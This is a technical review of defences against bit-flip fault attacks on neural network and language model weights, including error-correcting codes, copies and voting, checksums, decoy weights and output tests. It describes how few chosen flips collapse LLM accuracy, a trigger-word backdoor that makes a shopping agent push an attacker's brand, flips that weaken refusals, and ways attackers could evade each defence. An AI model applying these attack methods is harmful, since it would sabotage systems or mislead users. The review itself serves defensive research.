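*FlipLLM* (Khalil and Hoque, 2025) tested error correction on bits that its own attack had chosen. The attack scores weights by a mixture of magnitude and gradient, then uses reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to narrow the candidates to a handful. Five flips cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 69.9% to 0.21%. Flipping 10,000 random bits in the same layer only lowered it to 67.5%. Guessing among MMLU's four options would give about 25%, so the damaged model must have mostly stopped giving valid answers, which an operator would notice quickly.

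Khalil and Hoque then added an error-correcting code that repairs one wrong bit in each codeword and detects two. Llama's accuracy stayed at 69.8%. The accuracy of two other language models, DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-2 Large, also stayed within 0.1 percentage points of normal, whereas it was below 0.4% without the code.

The code could repair each flipped bit because no two were in the same codeword. Any working code of this type would have done the same, whether it covered only the listed bits or the whole memory. The experiment therefore confirms that error correction can stop these flips, but it provides little evidence about the value of selecting weights. Khalil and Hoque do not report a test in which the attacker searched again or aimed two flips at one codeword.

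Their other results suggest that a new search would have succeeded. The attack needed an average of 7.1 flips to bring accuracy close to zero when it ranked candidates by magnitude alone, 6.4 when it used gradients alone, and 5.0 when it used the mixture. The different scores evidently led to different sets of bits, so protecting one set of five would probably have left others available.

A list doesn't have to be complete to stop a fixed attack that depends on several flips together. In the *FlipLLM* experiments, accuracy held up after one or two flips and collapsed only after four or five, so blocking two or three of the chosen bits might have been enough. But *SBFA* (2025) describes an attack that can bring a large language model close to random guessing with a single flip, and a list that omits that bit offers no protection against it.

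Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents*, tested longer lists. They attacked language models working as shopping agents, which used other software to complete tasks in several steps. In one version of the attack, a word such as "sneakers" in the customer's request made the agent recommend the attacker's chosen brand, but the agent usually behaved normally on other requests. This version succeeded between 92.6% and 99.2% of the time on six unprotected models. When the researchers blocked changes to the 50, 75 or 100 bits that their attack had identified as most critical, it still succeeded more than 90% of the time on every model.

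The protected list came from the attack itself, so a mismatch between maps can't explain this failure. The models must have had enough other bits that could produce the same behaviour. An attack with a narrow aim may also have more options than one meant to destroy a model's general ability, but these experiments did not compare the two.

Protecting a large number of weights doesn't necessarily help either. *TFL* tested its attack on Qwen3-8B with the entire output layer protected, about 620 million weights or roughly 8% of the model. The attack still worked and needed only slightly more flips. A defender who protects one important layer and leaves the rest exposed may gain very little.

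Some evidence suggests that repeated searching helps protect language models, as it did VGG-11. In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked Mistral-7B, protected the weights the attack had found, and then let it search again. The number of flips the attack needed rose in each of three rounds, but three rounds are too few to show how many weights must be protected before the attack becomes impractical.

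Almalky and colleagues chose the weights by activation-weighted magnitude, using a public model with the same architecture as the target. They report that the same weights remained vulnerable after developers trained the model further for different tasks. This is more evidence that a defender could reuse an old list, but an attacker could also use the public model to work out which weights are likely to be on the list.

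### How long does the list have to be?

How many weights need protection depends on how many flips the attacker can make. In a test by Galil and colleagues, protecting 1% of ResNet-18's weights was enough against ten flips. In *SANAI* (2026), a ResNet-18 with 10% of its weights protected fell to 1.5% accuracy after 500 flips, even though an error-correcting code had repaired all the protected weights. At least 76% of the flips in that set of tests hit protected weights, so at most about 120 of the 500 could have caused the damage.

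The required length probably also grows with the model. The 24,000 bits that protected VGG-11 were about 0.03% of its total, and the same share of a language model with 8 billion 8-bit weights would be about 21 million bits. It isn't clear that the share should stay the same, but the failure of 100-bit lists in language models doesn't show that a list of several million bits would fail.

A defender can't build such a list with the most precise search methods. Khalil and Hoque's search took about 18 hours of GPU time to find five bits in Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, even a list of 24,000 bits would take about 86,000 hours. Later rounds would probably find more bits each, since the attack would need more flips to succeed, but the search would still take a long time. Simple scores such as magnitude or gradient times weight rank all the weights at once, so a list of 80 million weights takes about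 as long to compute as a list of 80.

A long, rough list of weights to protect is more practical than a short, precise one, because protecting a doubtful weight usually takes less work than checking whether it belongs on the list.

Moving memory rows is harder to scale up. A model with 8 billion one-byte weights fills about 980,000 rows of 8,192 bytes, but DNN-Defender could protect at most 55,000. If a list of 21 million bits were spread evenly through the model, each row would contain about 21 of them, so every row would need protection. The defence could work only if the listed bits were concentrated in a small part of the memory.

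These estimates are for integer weights. In floating-point format, flipping the top exponent bit of one chosen weight reduced accuracy on mathematics problems to 0% in each of the three language models that Galil and colleagues tested. Since random flips of that bit can do almost as much harm, a defender could protect it in every weight, without needing a map. In a 16-bit format, that means protecting one bit in 16, or 6.25% of the model.

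## How does error correction on selected weights work?

Engineers usually judge an error-correcting code by how many wrong bits it leaves behind. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (2020) argues that a code for a neural network's weights should instead preserve the model's accuracy, which means finding the weights that accuracy depends on most. Schmedding, Yang and colleagues used a gradient-based score to find these weights in image models with safety-critical uses, such as self-driving cars, because tripling all the data would add too much overhead there.

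A defender can also save check bits by leaving the low-order bits of each weight unprotected, since errors there do little harm. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) reports that the lowest six bits of float16 numbers and the lowest four of bfloat16 numbers could be left unprotected in every workload tested. Protecting only the higher bits made the error-correction circuitry 27.8% smaller. *UniCASE* (2026) combines a 16-bit number format with an error-correcting code that mainly protects the most critical bits. This kept classification accuracy close to the level achieved with a conventional code, while using fewer check bits and up to 30% less encoding and decoding logic.

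A method called SANAI selects both weights and bits, and its published tests include deliberate attacks as well as random errors.

### How SANAI encodes a model

*SANAI* is about models with integer weights. To choose which layers of an image model to protect, the defender measures each layer's sensitivity by flipping 2% of its bits. The defender then protects layers, starting with the most sensitive, until the protected layers contain a set share of the model's weights. In the tests with random errors, this share was usually about 20% for classifiers of small images and 40% for ImageNet classifiers and language models.

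Choosing whole layers is simple but imprecise. In ResNet-18, the 1% of weights with the highest estimated attack damage are in layers that hold 24.8% of the model, so most of the protected weights are included only because they share a layer with these. However, protecting whole layers means that small errors in the ranking of individual weights don't matter.

In the fragile layers, SANAI encodes only the top few bits of each weight, usually three or four. It uses a BCH code, a relative of Hamming's code that can repair several errors per codeword. The stronger of SANAI's two main versions adds 88 check bits to every 48 data bits and repairs up to 12 errors per codeword. With four protected bits per weight, each codeword covers 12 weights. By comparison, modern GPU memory has 16 check bits for every 256 data bits, according to *RangeGuard* (2026).

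SANAI hides the check bits in the low-order bits of weights in the robust layers, so the model takes up no more memory. In the simplest version, each check bit replaces the lowest bit of one weight in these "carrier" layers, so a stored 37 either stays 37 or becomes 36. SANAI first scrambles the check bits with a secret key, flipping about half of them, and the computer uses the same key to unscramble them when it reads the model. The check bits look random to anyone without the key.

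The key also determines which weights in a layer share a codeword, so an attacker without it can't tell how they are grouped. SANAI scatters neighbouring weights among many codewords so that each codeword receives only a few of the flips in a cluster. If neighbours shared a codeword, a cluster of flips in a sensitive region could easily exceed what the code can repair.

### How often a codeword fails

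A codeword fails when it contains more errors than the code can repair. If each of its n exposed bits flips independently with probability p, and the code repairs up to t errors, the probability of failure is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = t + 1 to i = n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits are wrong. In SANAI's main tests, t is 12, and n is 48 because the tests assume that the check bits contain no errors. At a bit error rate of 6%, the term for exactly 13 errors is 193 billion × 0.06¹³ × 0.94³⁵, or about 2.9 in a million. The terms for 14 or more errors raise the total to 3.4 in a million.

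Protecting the top three bits of 19.3% of the weights in the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 takes about 135,000 codewords. The formula gives the following results.

| Bit error rate | Average errors per codeword | Probability that a codeword fails | Expected failures among 135,000 codewords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.4 | about 1 in a billion | 0.0002 |
| 6% | 2.9 | 3.4 in a million | 0.5 |
| 12% | 5.8 | 0.35% | 470 |
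| 20% | 9.6 | 15% | 20,000 |

*SANAI* gives the same probabilities for 6% and 20% but prints 1.3 in 10,000 for 3%. That must be a mistake, since a lower error rate can't make failure more likely.

The measured accuracy fits the table well. ResNet-18 scored 95.1% without errors, 94.5% at an error rate of 6% and 93.1% at 12%, then dropped to 44.1% at 20%. Weaker codes failed at much lower error rates. At an error rate of 12%, ResNet-50 scored 77.3% on ImageNet with the code that repairs 12 errors and 9.2% with one that repairs 8.

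These error rates are far higher than an attacker would need. A 6% rate in the protected layers of ResNet-18 means about a million wrong bits, which might happen in memory run at very low voltage to save power. An attacker flips far fewer bits but can concentrate them, so whether the correction works depends on the largest number of errors in any one codeword, not the average.

### How much of a model the check bits can cover

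Because the check bits have to fit inside the carriers, SANAI can protect only part of a model. The stronger code needs 88/48, or about 1.83, check bits for each data bit, so a weight with three protected bits needs 5.5 check bits. Each carrier weight has room for five. If ρ is the share of weights that the defender protects and all the others are carriers, the check bits fit as long as

5.5ρ ≤ 5(1 − ρ)

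This makes the maximum coverage 5/10.5, or 48%. With four protected bits, each weight needs 7.33 check bits, and the maximum coverage falls to 5/12.33, or 41%.

Coverage near the maximum makes the carrier weights much less precise. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values and five hidden bits have 32 possible combinations, which leaves an average of eight values for each combination. Even if those eight are evenly spaced, some weights must move by 16 steps, about an eighth of the size of the largest weight. The paper's claim that each carrier weight changes by at most one step therefore can't be true when the weight holds five hidden bits.

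SANAI reports that encoding did not change the accuracy of its CIFAR models. One reason may be that the check bits fill only about a quarter of the available space at 20% coverage with three protected bits. At 40% coverage with four protected bits, they fill 98% of it, so a defender should measure the encoded model's accuracy before relying on coverage this high.

Storing the check bits in separate memory would avoid the problem. At 20% coverage with three protected bits, they would add 1.1 bits per weight, or about 14% to the size of an 8-bit model. SANAI's lighter code adds 32 check bits to 96 data bits and repairs up to four errors. At 10% coverage with four protected bits, it would add less than 2%. The main attack tests on image models used this lighter code, so hiding the check bits saves little memory there.

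Hiding the check bits also becomes impractical at lower precision. With 4-bit weights, the researchers estimate that they would need about 70% of the model's bits, while the carriers would have room for only 18%. Many people run language models with 4-bit weights and would need another method or extra memory.

### Tests against chosen flips

The main SANAI attack test on image models used progressive bit search to choose 500 bit flips and protected 10% of the weights with the lighter code. It applied the same flips to two layouts, one where neighbouring weights shared codewords and one where the key scattered them across codewords. The table shows accuracy in percent. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

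| Model and images | No attack | 500 flips, neighbours share codewords | 500 flips, weights scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 10.1 | 94.9 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 35.0 | 94.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.1 | 1.2 | 75.5 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 75.8 | 0.9 | 75.8 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.8 | 1.7 | 81.9 |

Error correction without scattering did not improve ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The model scored 10.1%, about the level of random guessing, both with no protection and when neighbouring weights shared codewords. In that shared layout, 22 codewords received more bit flips than the code could repair, with as many as 14 in one codeword. Scattering reduced the maximum to three flips per codeword, and accuracy recovered to 94.9%.

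With 10% of the model protected, ResNet-18 did not recover on ImageNet because flips in the other 90% did too much damage. It still scored 75.4% after 100 flips and 50.6% after 250. ResNet-50 withstood 500 flips with the same share protected, so closely related models can need quite different amounts of protection.

Compact networks were harder to protect. With 10% coverage and the stronger code, MobileNet-V2 recovered to only 64.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and EfficientNet-B0 stayed at 10.3%, no better than guessing. This agrees with Galil and colleagues' result for MobileNet-V2 and further suggests that damaging weights are less concentrated in compact networks.

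SANAI also defended against a targeted attack that makes a model mistake one category of image for another. It cut the attack's success rate from 93–98% to 0–8%, because nearly all of the attack's flips hit protected weights.

For language models, the researchers used the stronger code with four protected bits per weight. Each codeword then covers 12 weights and can repair 12 errors. Each weight has one sign bit, so an attacker who flips only sign bits can never cause more errors than the code can repair. In the SANAI tests, AttentionBreaker, one of the attacks in Wang and colleagues' comparison, flipped only sign bits. Ten flips cut the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MMLU test from 71.0% to 27.0%, and SANAI restored every weight exactly. It also restored every weight after an attack with 1.17 million sign flips. The researchers call that attack adaptive because it took the correction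 into account, but an attack limited to sign bits could not succeed.

The defence's effectiveness depended on which sensitivity score was used to choose the protected layers. Ranking the layers of Qwen2-0.5B by weight magnitude left all ten flips in one attack outside the protected 40% of the model, and accuracy stayed at 25.8%, the same as with no defence. Ranking by gradient times weight put all ten inside the protected set, even at 10% coverage, and accuracy returned to 45.6%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gradient ranking had to cover 30% of the weights, because at 20% the attacked layer was still outside the protected set and the defence had no effect.

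The test of the gradient ranking may have been unusually easy, because the defender and the attacker both computed gradients on four MMLU prompts and combined them with magnitude. An attacker who used different data or had a narrower goal might have chosen layers that the defender's ranking missed.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knew how the code worked and which weights shared codewords. Without keyed scattering, this attacker needed about 600 errors to do as much harm to Qwen2-0.5B as 26 flips did to the unprotected model, or about 23 times as many. With scattering, an attacker who lacked the key caused no lasting damage with as many as 1,300 errors, but one who had the key could still defeat the code. Requiring 23 times as many errors would help against Rowhammer but would do little against malicious software that can write to memory freely.

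### The assumptions behind the SANAI results

SANAI's main tests with random errors put errors only in the protected layers and leave the rest of the model, including the check bits, clean. Ordinary faults can hit any part of a model, although an attack on sensitive layers might leave the other layers alone, and a defender could keep the check bits in more reliable memory. If the 88 check bits were as exposed as the 48 data bits, a codeword would average 8.2 errors at an error rate of 6%. About 1 in 15 codewords would fail, compared with 1 in 290,000 when the check bits stay clean.

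The researchers also ran one test in which the carriers had errors too. ResNet-18 still scored 93.9% on CIFAR-10 at an error rate of 6%, and 89.3% at 12%. The 89.3% is hard to explain, because at that rate 136 exposed bits would contain 16 errors on average, and the code can repair only 12. The researchers attribute the result to the scattering of the check bits, but scattering only spreads errors more evenly and can't lower their average number.

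Other results in the same paper show that errors in the check bits can do serious harm. At an error rate of 6%, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B did not change when none of the check bits had errors. In the runs that measured MMLU accuracy, some of the check bits were in the layers with errors, and accuracy fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. The researchers attribute the drop to the placement of those check bits.

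The language-model tests also put no errors in the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, or the output layer, which turns numbers back into words. SANAI doesn't protect these layers. This is a large omission, because Chen and colleagues found that the embedding layer was the most sensitive part of GPT-2. In their tests, a 1% error rate in the embeddings lowered accuracy on MMLU from 45.2% to 29.1%, while the same rate in the MLP blocks lowered it to 39.2%. The embeddings hold nearly a third of the weights in the small version of GPT-2, so SANAI's results for that model don't show how well the whole model would survive random errors.

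The defence also depends on the key. With a wrong key, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 44.6% at an error rate of 3%, so a defender who loses the key also loses the protection. The computer needs the key for every repair, but an attacker must not be able to read it. SANAI's hardware design stores a secret in fuses on the chip and uses a simple circuit to expand it into a longer key. The researchers acknowledge that this circuit is more predictable than a proper cipher, which would take up more of the chip.

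That hardware only detects errors, and software corrects them. In a simulated accelerator, the hardware added 0.41% to the logic area and caused no delay. Its warning doesn't stop the calculation, so the model may use a damaged weight before the software repairs it. Correcting errors in the hardware would have needed a buffer as large as the whole weight file.

### E3-CODE and other hidden check bits

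Methods before SANAI also hid check bits inside weights. An early one, weight nulling, sets a weight to zero when its check bit shows an error. In *Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network* (2022), Lee and Yang describe a code that repairs the weight instead. On average, models using this code withstood error rates 122.5 times higher than those using weight nulling before accuracy dropped.

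E3-CODE, which Kamineni, Rahaman and colleagues published in 2026, also repairs weights without retraining. According to *SANAI*, it applies one policy to all layers and bit positions and needs little or no extra memory. It keeps the check bits next to the data they protect, so a burst of errors in one place can damage both. It also has no secret key.

The SANAI researchers compared the methods at a bit error rate of 6%, with errors in bursts. The table shows how much of its error-free accuracy each model kept. E3-CODE-H is a stronger version of E3-CODE.

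| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Yang's code | 86% | 29% | 58% |
| E3-CODE | 92% | 52% | 72% |
| E3-CODE-H | 98% | 92% | 94% |
| SANAI | 97% | 99% | 97% |

E3-CODE-H came close to SANAI on average and did slightly better on ResNet-50. The comparison probably favours SANAI, because SANAI's fault model keeps its check bits free of errors, while E3-CODE's check bits are among the weights that the bursts hit. The other methods' results also come from the E3-CODE paper, which used different trained models. SANAI's advantage of three percentage points over E3-CODE-H is therefore weak evidence that measuring layer sensitivity improves on a uniform code. SANAI has a clearer advantage against attackers, because E3-CODE lacks keyed scattering.

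### Protecting only the top exponent bit

Floating-point weights allow a simpler approach, because much of the danger comes from errors in one bit position. *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* (Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues, 2026) proposes MSET, which protects the top exponent bit of every weight. MSET overwrites the two lowest fraction bits with copies of the top exponent bit. Before the model runs, a majority vote among the three copies repairs the bit if one copy is wrong. The method needs no sensitivity map of individual weights and no extra memory, but the vote adds a little running time.

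The MSET tests used two small image models with 5.7 million weights each, in 32-bit and 16-bit floating point. Losing the two fraction bits had no measurable effect on accuracy. With standard memory error correction, which repairs one error in each 64-bit or 128-bit line of memory, the models stayed accurate up to an error rate of 1 in 100,000. With MSET they still worked at 3 in 100,000, and with both methods combined they withstood 1 in 10,000. Standard error correction adds 12.5% to the memory for 64-bit lines and 7% for 128-bit lines.

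A rough calculation shows how a simple majority vote can do better than a full error-correcting code. At an error rate p of 3 in 100,000, about 170 top exponent bits would flip in an unprotected 32-bit model. The vote fails only if at least two of the three copies are wrong, which has a probability of about 3p². This leaves an average of 0.015 wrong top exponent bits in the whole model.

The standard code fails when two errors hit the same line. With 64-bit lines, this would happen in about six or seven of the model's 2.8 million lines. Most of those errors would be in harmless bits, but on average 0.36 top exponent bits would be wrong, about 24 times as many as with MSET. MSET leaves about 5,000 errors in other bits, but few of them affect these models much.

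MSET may be less suitable for large language models, many of which use bfloat16. That format has only seven fraction bits, so giving up two would reduce precision more than in float16, which has ten. Ahmadilivani and colleagues did not test bfloat16. They also tested only random errors, whereas an attacker could defeat the vote by flipping two of the three copies.

FlipGuard, the defence that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, corrects flipped bits without needing copies. It keeps all weights smaller than 2 during fine-tuning, so that their top exponent bit is 0. When the model runs, FlipGuard forces that bit to 0, which repairs it if it has flipped to 1. FlipGuard also flips random bits in the model during fine-tuning and trains it to give the same outputs as it would without the flips.

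The table shows GPT-2's accuracy, in percent, at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. Without errors, it scored 92.7%. The error rates appear to be the share of the model's numbers that had one flipped bit, so they are not comparable with the bit error rates for SANAI and MSET.

| Defence | 1% of numbers with a flipped bit | 10% of numbers with a flipped bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 60.8 |
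| Training with flips | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| Top exponent bit forced to 0 | 78.3 | 71.6 |
| Both | 80.6 | 74.1 |

Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, took 22% longer with the full method. Forcing the bit to 0 requires only a simple operation on each weight.

At the lower error rate, forcing the bit to 0 recovered surprisingly little, less than three of the 17 percentage points that GPT-2 had lost. If 1% of 124 million 32-bit weights each had one random flip, about 39,000 of the flips would hit the top exponent bit. An unprotected model should have failed completely, but GPT-2 still scored 75.6% on a task where guessing gives about 50%. The simulated errors may have been milder than the description suggests, so these results are not a good guide to how much FlipGuard would help on real hardware.

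Regardless of these figures, forcing the bit to 0 works however many top exponent bits an attacker flips, as long as the computer does it every time it reads the weights, whereas MSET's vote can fail. Neither method protects sign bits, so a defender would still need a sensitivity map to choose which ones to protect.

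## How can copies and monitoring repair changed weights?

A majority vote among three copies, like the one in MSET, can protect any bit, including the sign bits that MSET leaves exposed. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote fails if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The total is

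P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 0.01, P is about 0.0003. Among a million protected bits, about 300 would still be wrong after the vote, compared with 10,000 if the computer stored each bit only once. Voting reduces the error rate by a larger factor when errors are rarer, about 330 at p = 0.001.

### When an attacker can reach the copies

The formula doesn't apply to an attacker who knows where the copies are, because the errors are no longer independent. Someone who can write to memory freely can change two copies instead of one, and the vote then returns the wrong value.

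A Rowhammer attacker has less freedom because only some memory cells can flip under disturbance. Suppose these cells make up a share f of the memory and are scattered at random. The attacker can defeat the vote on a given bit only if at least two of its three cells can flip, which has probability 3f² − 2f³. If f is 1%, keeping three copies makes a given bit about 34 times less likely to be within the attacker's reach. But an attacker with 10,000 equally useful bits to choose from would still expect to find about three that can be changed.

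### Copying only selected sign bits

Galil and colleagues suggest storing several copies of every sign bit and taking a vote when the model runs. To save memory, they propose copying only the sign bits of high-scoring weights. In a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, two extra copies of every sign bit would take up 2 gigabytes, or 12.5% of the model's size. For the top 1% of weights, the copies would take up 20 megabytes.

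The computer also has to identify which weights have copies. It takes 33 bits to number one weight among 8 billion, so a simple list of 80 million positions would fill 330 megabytes, far more than the copies. The list and copies together would still be only about 2% of the model's size. A defender could avoid the list by choosing whole layers. Choosing the weights with the largest magnitudes would also work against sign flips, which don't change magnitude, so the computer could find the same weights again.

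Codes that repair weights in place can use less memory than two full copies, as the lighter code in *SANAI* does.

### Restoring weights from a clean copy

Two copies of a weight are enough to reveal an error, but not to show which copy is wrong. If one copy is stored where errors and attackers can't reach it, the defender can use it to replace the other. With such a copy, any method that detects damage can also repair it.

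*SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to small models on devices such as drones and satellites. The GPU runs the model, while a clean copy of the weights stays in the computer's main memory. After the GPU finishes each layer, SAVE copies that layer's weights back and compares them with the clean ones while the GPU works on the next layer. If they differ, SAVE restarts the calculation from the damaged layer.

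SAVE checks every weight, so it doesn't need a sensitivity map to choose which to watch. It does analyse which bits can change harmlessly, so that it can do less checking of the model's intermediate values. In a test on the 374 million weight bits of a ResNet-18, this analysis labelled 76.5% as harmless, and none of those caused harm when flipped alone.

SAVE increased running time by about 8% on average, whereas doing every calculation three times tripled it. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal after roughly 4,000 bit flips. SAVE needs extra main memory equal to the size of the model, and it was tested under the assumption that errors are random and never affect the clean copy.

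Comparing every weight this often would be impractical for a large language model. Sending back a 16-gigabyte model over a link that carries 32 gigabytes per second takes half a second, and such a model may produce dozens of words in that time. A defender could compare the weights every few minutes instead, but users might receive bad answers between comparisons.

Reloading a large model can be slow too. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) point out in *BitFlipScope* that storage and network speeds limit how fast a system can load a clean copy, and that stored copies can contain errors. Restoring the weights also doesn't stop an attacker from flipping the same bits again. DNN-Defender, the method of Zhou and colleagues, instead moves memory rows before their bits can flip.

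### Checksums over groups of weights

A checksum is a short number computed from a larger block of data, and it usually changes if the data change. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) used checksums to protect image models with 8-bit integer weights. It divides each layer into groups, adds up the weights in each group to get a sum M, and keeps two bits. These record whether M/128 and M/256, each rounded down, are odd or even.

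Suppose the weights in a group sum to 300. Dividing by 128 and rounding down gives 2, which is even. Doing the same with 256 gives 1, which is odd. If an attacker flips the top bit of a positive weight, the sum falls by 128 to 172. The results are now 1, which is odd, and 0, which is even, so neither matches the stored record.

Two flips in the same group could cancel if one added 128 and the other subtracted it. To make this hard to arrange, RADAR uses a secret key to reverse the signs of some weights before adding them. It also builds each group from weights that are far apart in memory.

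RADAR covers every weight and doesn't need a map of the most sensitive ones, but it depends on knowing which bit positions attackers prefer. In 100 runs of progressive bit search with ten flips each, all 1,000 flips in a ResNet-20 and 913 of the 1,000 in a ResNet-18 hit top bits. Flips in lower bits change the sum less, so the two check bits often miss them.

The computer checks the weights as it loads them, before using them. On ResNet-18, this check caught about 95% of bit flips, and in a simulation it added 1.8% to the running time. With 512 weights per group, the check bits took up only 5.6 kilobytes. False alarms shouldn't occur while the check bits are intact, because unchanged weights always give the same sum.

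RADAR has no clean copy, so it sets all the weights in a damaged group to zero. Ten bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%. Zeroing the damaged groups brought it back to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and 66.3% with groups of 128. The abstract reports a recovery to above 69%, but the paper's detailed results don't support this. Some of the remaining loss comes from zeroing the healthy weights in those groups, which a clean copy would have avoided.

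### Decoy weights

*NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) influences which weights an attacker chooses. It multiplies the outputs of a few randomly chosen neurons by a factor such as 2 and divides the weights that use those outputs by the same factor. If a neuron's output is 3 and the next weight is 0.4, their product is 1.2. Doubling the output to 6 and halving the weight to 0.2 leaves the product unchanged, but an error of 1 in that weight now changes the product by 6 instead of 3.

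The chosen weight's gradient also doubles, which moves the weight up the attacker's sensitivity map. The defender therefore doesn't have to predict which weights will rank highly.

The decoys made up less than 1% of the neurons in most of the models tested. NeuroPots verifies their weights with a checksum each time the model runs and restores any changed weights from a clean copy in secure memory. For ResNet-34, the copy took up 99 kilobytes, or 0.5% of the model's size, and the checks added 5.1% to the running time. Adding the decoys lowered the model's accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

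In tests with seven kinds of attack on six models, every attack changed at least one decoy weight, so NeuroPots detected all of them. Liu and colleagues counted a repair as successful if accuracy returned to within three percentage points of its original level. Repairs succeeded after 90% of attacks with ordinary progressive bit search. The rate was 85% when the attacker could flip only one bit per memory page, as in a realistic Rowhammer attack. It fell to between 75% and 82% for attackers who knew decoys existed but not where they were.

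Repair can succeed even if some flips miss the decoys. In one attack on VGG-16, 10 of the 13 flips hit decoy weights, and restoring only those weights raised accuracy from 10.7% to 90.3%. Liu and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, but an exact checksum should raise no alarms while the weights are unchanged.

An attacker who knows exactly where the decoys are can avoid them. To make this harder, Liu and colleagues added more decoys to ResNet-20 and reduced the sensitivity of other neurons. With 2.4% of the weights as decoys, such an attacker needed 243 flips instead of 14.

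### Testing the model's output

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) detects and repairs damage to a language model without using a sensitivity map. After each user's prompt, it gives the model the same test input and compares the numbers in the model's final layer with a stored reference, which takes up less than a kilobyte. Any difference counts as damage. The check happens before the user sees the reply, so the system can repair the model and generate a new reply.

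Longer test inputs catch more errors but take more time. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with single random bit flips. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Length of test input | Flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 tokens | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 100 tokens | 89.6% | 2.2% |
| 200 tokens | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 98.1% | 17.0% |

With 200 tokens, LM-Fix's detection rate ranged from 91.1% to 99.8% across ten models, and the added time ranged from 1.0% to 7.7%. Five of the ten models fell short of the abstract's figure of more than 94%. However, most of the missed flips were in low-order bits and had almost no effect on perplexity. LM-Fix also detected every tested version of two published attacks that weaken a model's refusals by flipping 5 to 25 bits.

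To repair changed weights, LM-Fix first finds the layer whose output has changed, then narrows the search to particular rows and columns of weights. It stores the results of multiplying each layer's weights by known numbers, rather than a full copy of the model. For example, if one stored result is 5a + 3b = 21 and weight b is intact and equals 2, then a must be 3. With enough of these equations, LM-Fix can restore up to 50 weights per layer exactly. The stored results increase memory use by 1.9% to 5%, and the repair was more than 100 times faster than reloading the model.

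Tahmasivand and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate. An exact comparison might raise false alarms after a software or hardware change, because GPUs can produce slightly different results when they add floating-point numbers in a different order.

A fixed input also can't test every weight. The embedding layer has a separate row of weights for each token in the model's vocabulary, and a 200-token input reads at most 200 of these rows. Damage to the other rows would go unnoticed unless the model reused them in its output layer. Karamat and colleagues object that attackers could look for flips the fixed input doesn't reveal.

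### Finding the damaged part

BitFlipScope diagnoses a language model after something has gone wrong. If a clean copy is available, it runs both models on the same inputs and finds the first block of layers where their internal values diverge. It then compares the weights in that block and replaces the damaged ones. This restored full accuracy in every test.

Without a clean copy, BitFlipScope changes how strongly each block affects the rest of the model. A block normally adds its result F(h) to its input h. BitFlipScope multiplies that result by a factor α, so the output becomes

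h + α × F(h)

BitFlipScope tries values of α between 0.6 and 1.4 on one block at a time and measures the loss on test questions. Changing α in a healthy block usually changes the loss only slightly. In a damaged block, raising α made the loss much worse, while lowering α reduced it. BitFlipScope thus maps the sensitivity of whole blocks after the damage and uses the map to find the fault.

This search located the right block in all eight single-flip tests on two Llama models. It raised no false alarms on an undamaged model with 3 billion weights. Karamat and colleagues estimate that the search needs as few as 64 passes through the model, but each pass covers at least 64 questions. The model must therefore produce more than 4,000 answers, which is too slow to do after every prompt but reasonable after an alarm.

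If BitFlipScope can't replace the damaged weights, it switches off the whole block that contains them. One flip reduced the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU from 61% to 3.2%, and switching off the damaged block raised it to 51%. The larger model's accuracy fell from 69% to 3.9% and recovered to 56%.

These flips nearly destroyed the models, so their effects were easy to measure. Damage that only weakened refusals might not change the loss on general questions, so a defender would need to repeat the search with harmful requests. Karamat and colleagues did not test whether the models still refused such requests after losing a block.

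### Hardware activity counters

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) monitors the values that a model computes as it runs, without checking the stored weights. Counters built into the chip record statistics for each layer, such as the share of values near zero, the spread of the values and how much they differ from a stored profile. A small classifier called PULSE then classifies the pattern as normal or abnormal. BARE-AI doesn't use a sensitivity map or keep a copy of the weights.

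After an alarm, BARE-AI looks for the layers whose statistics have changed most. It scores each layer by the average change in its statistics, measuring each change as a fraction of the statistic's normal value. For example, if a layer has two statistics, and one falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while the other rises from 2 to 3, the changes are 0.2 and 0.5, so the layer's score is 0.35. Layers with unusually high scores go on to the repair step.

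For each weight w in those layers, BARE-AI calculates

z = (w − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's weights before the damage. If z is too far from zero, BARE-AI resets the weight to μ. This requires only two stored numbers per layer.

The table shows how well the method worked in the main repair tests. All figures except the number of flips are percentages.

| Model | Detection accuracy | Bit flips | Accuracy before attack | After attack | After repair |
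|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.8 | 15 | 69.8 | 0.1 | 67.4 |
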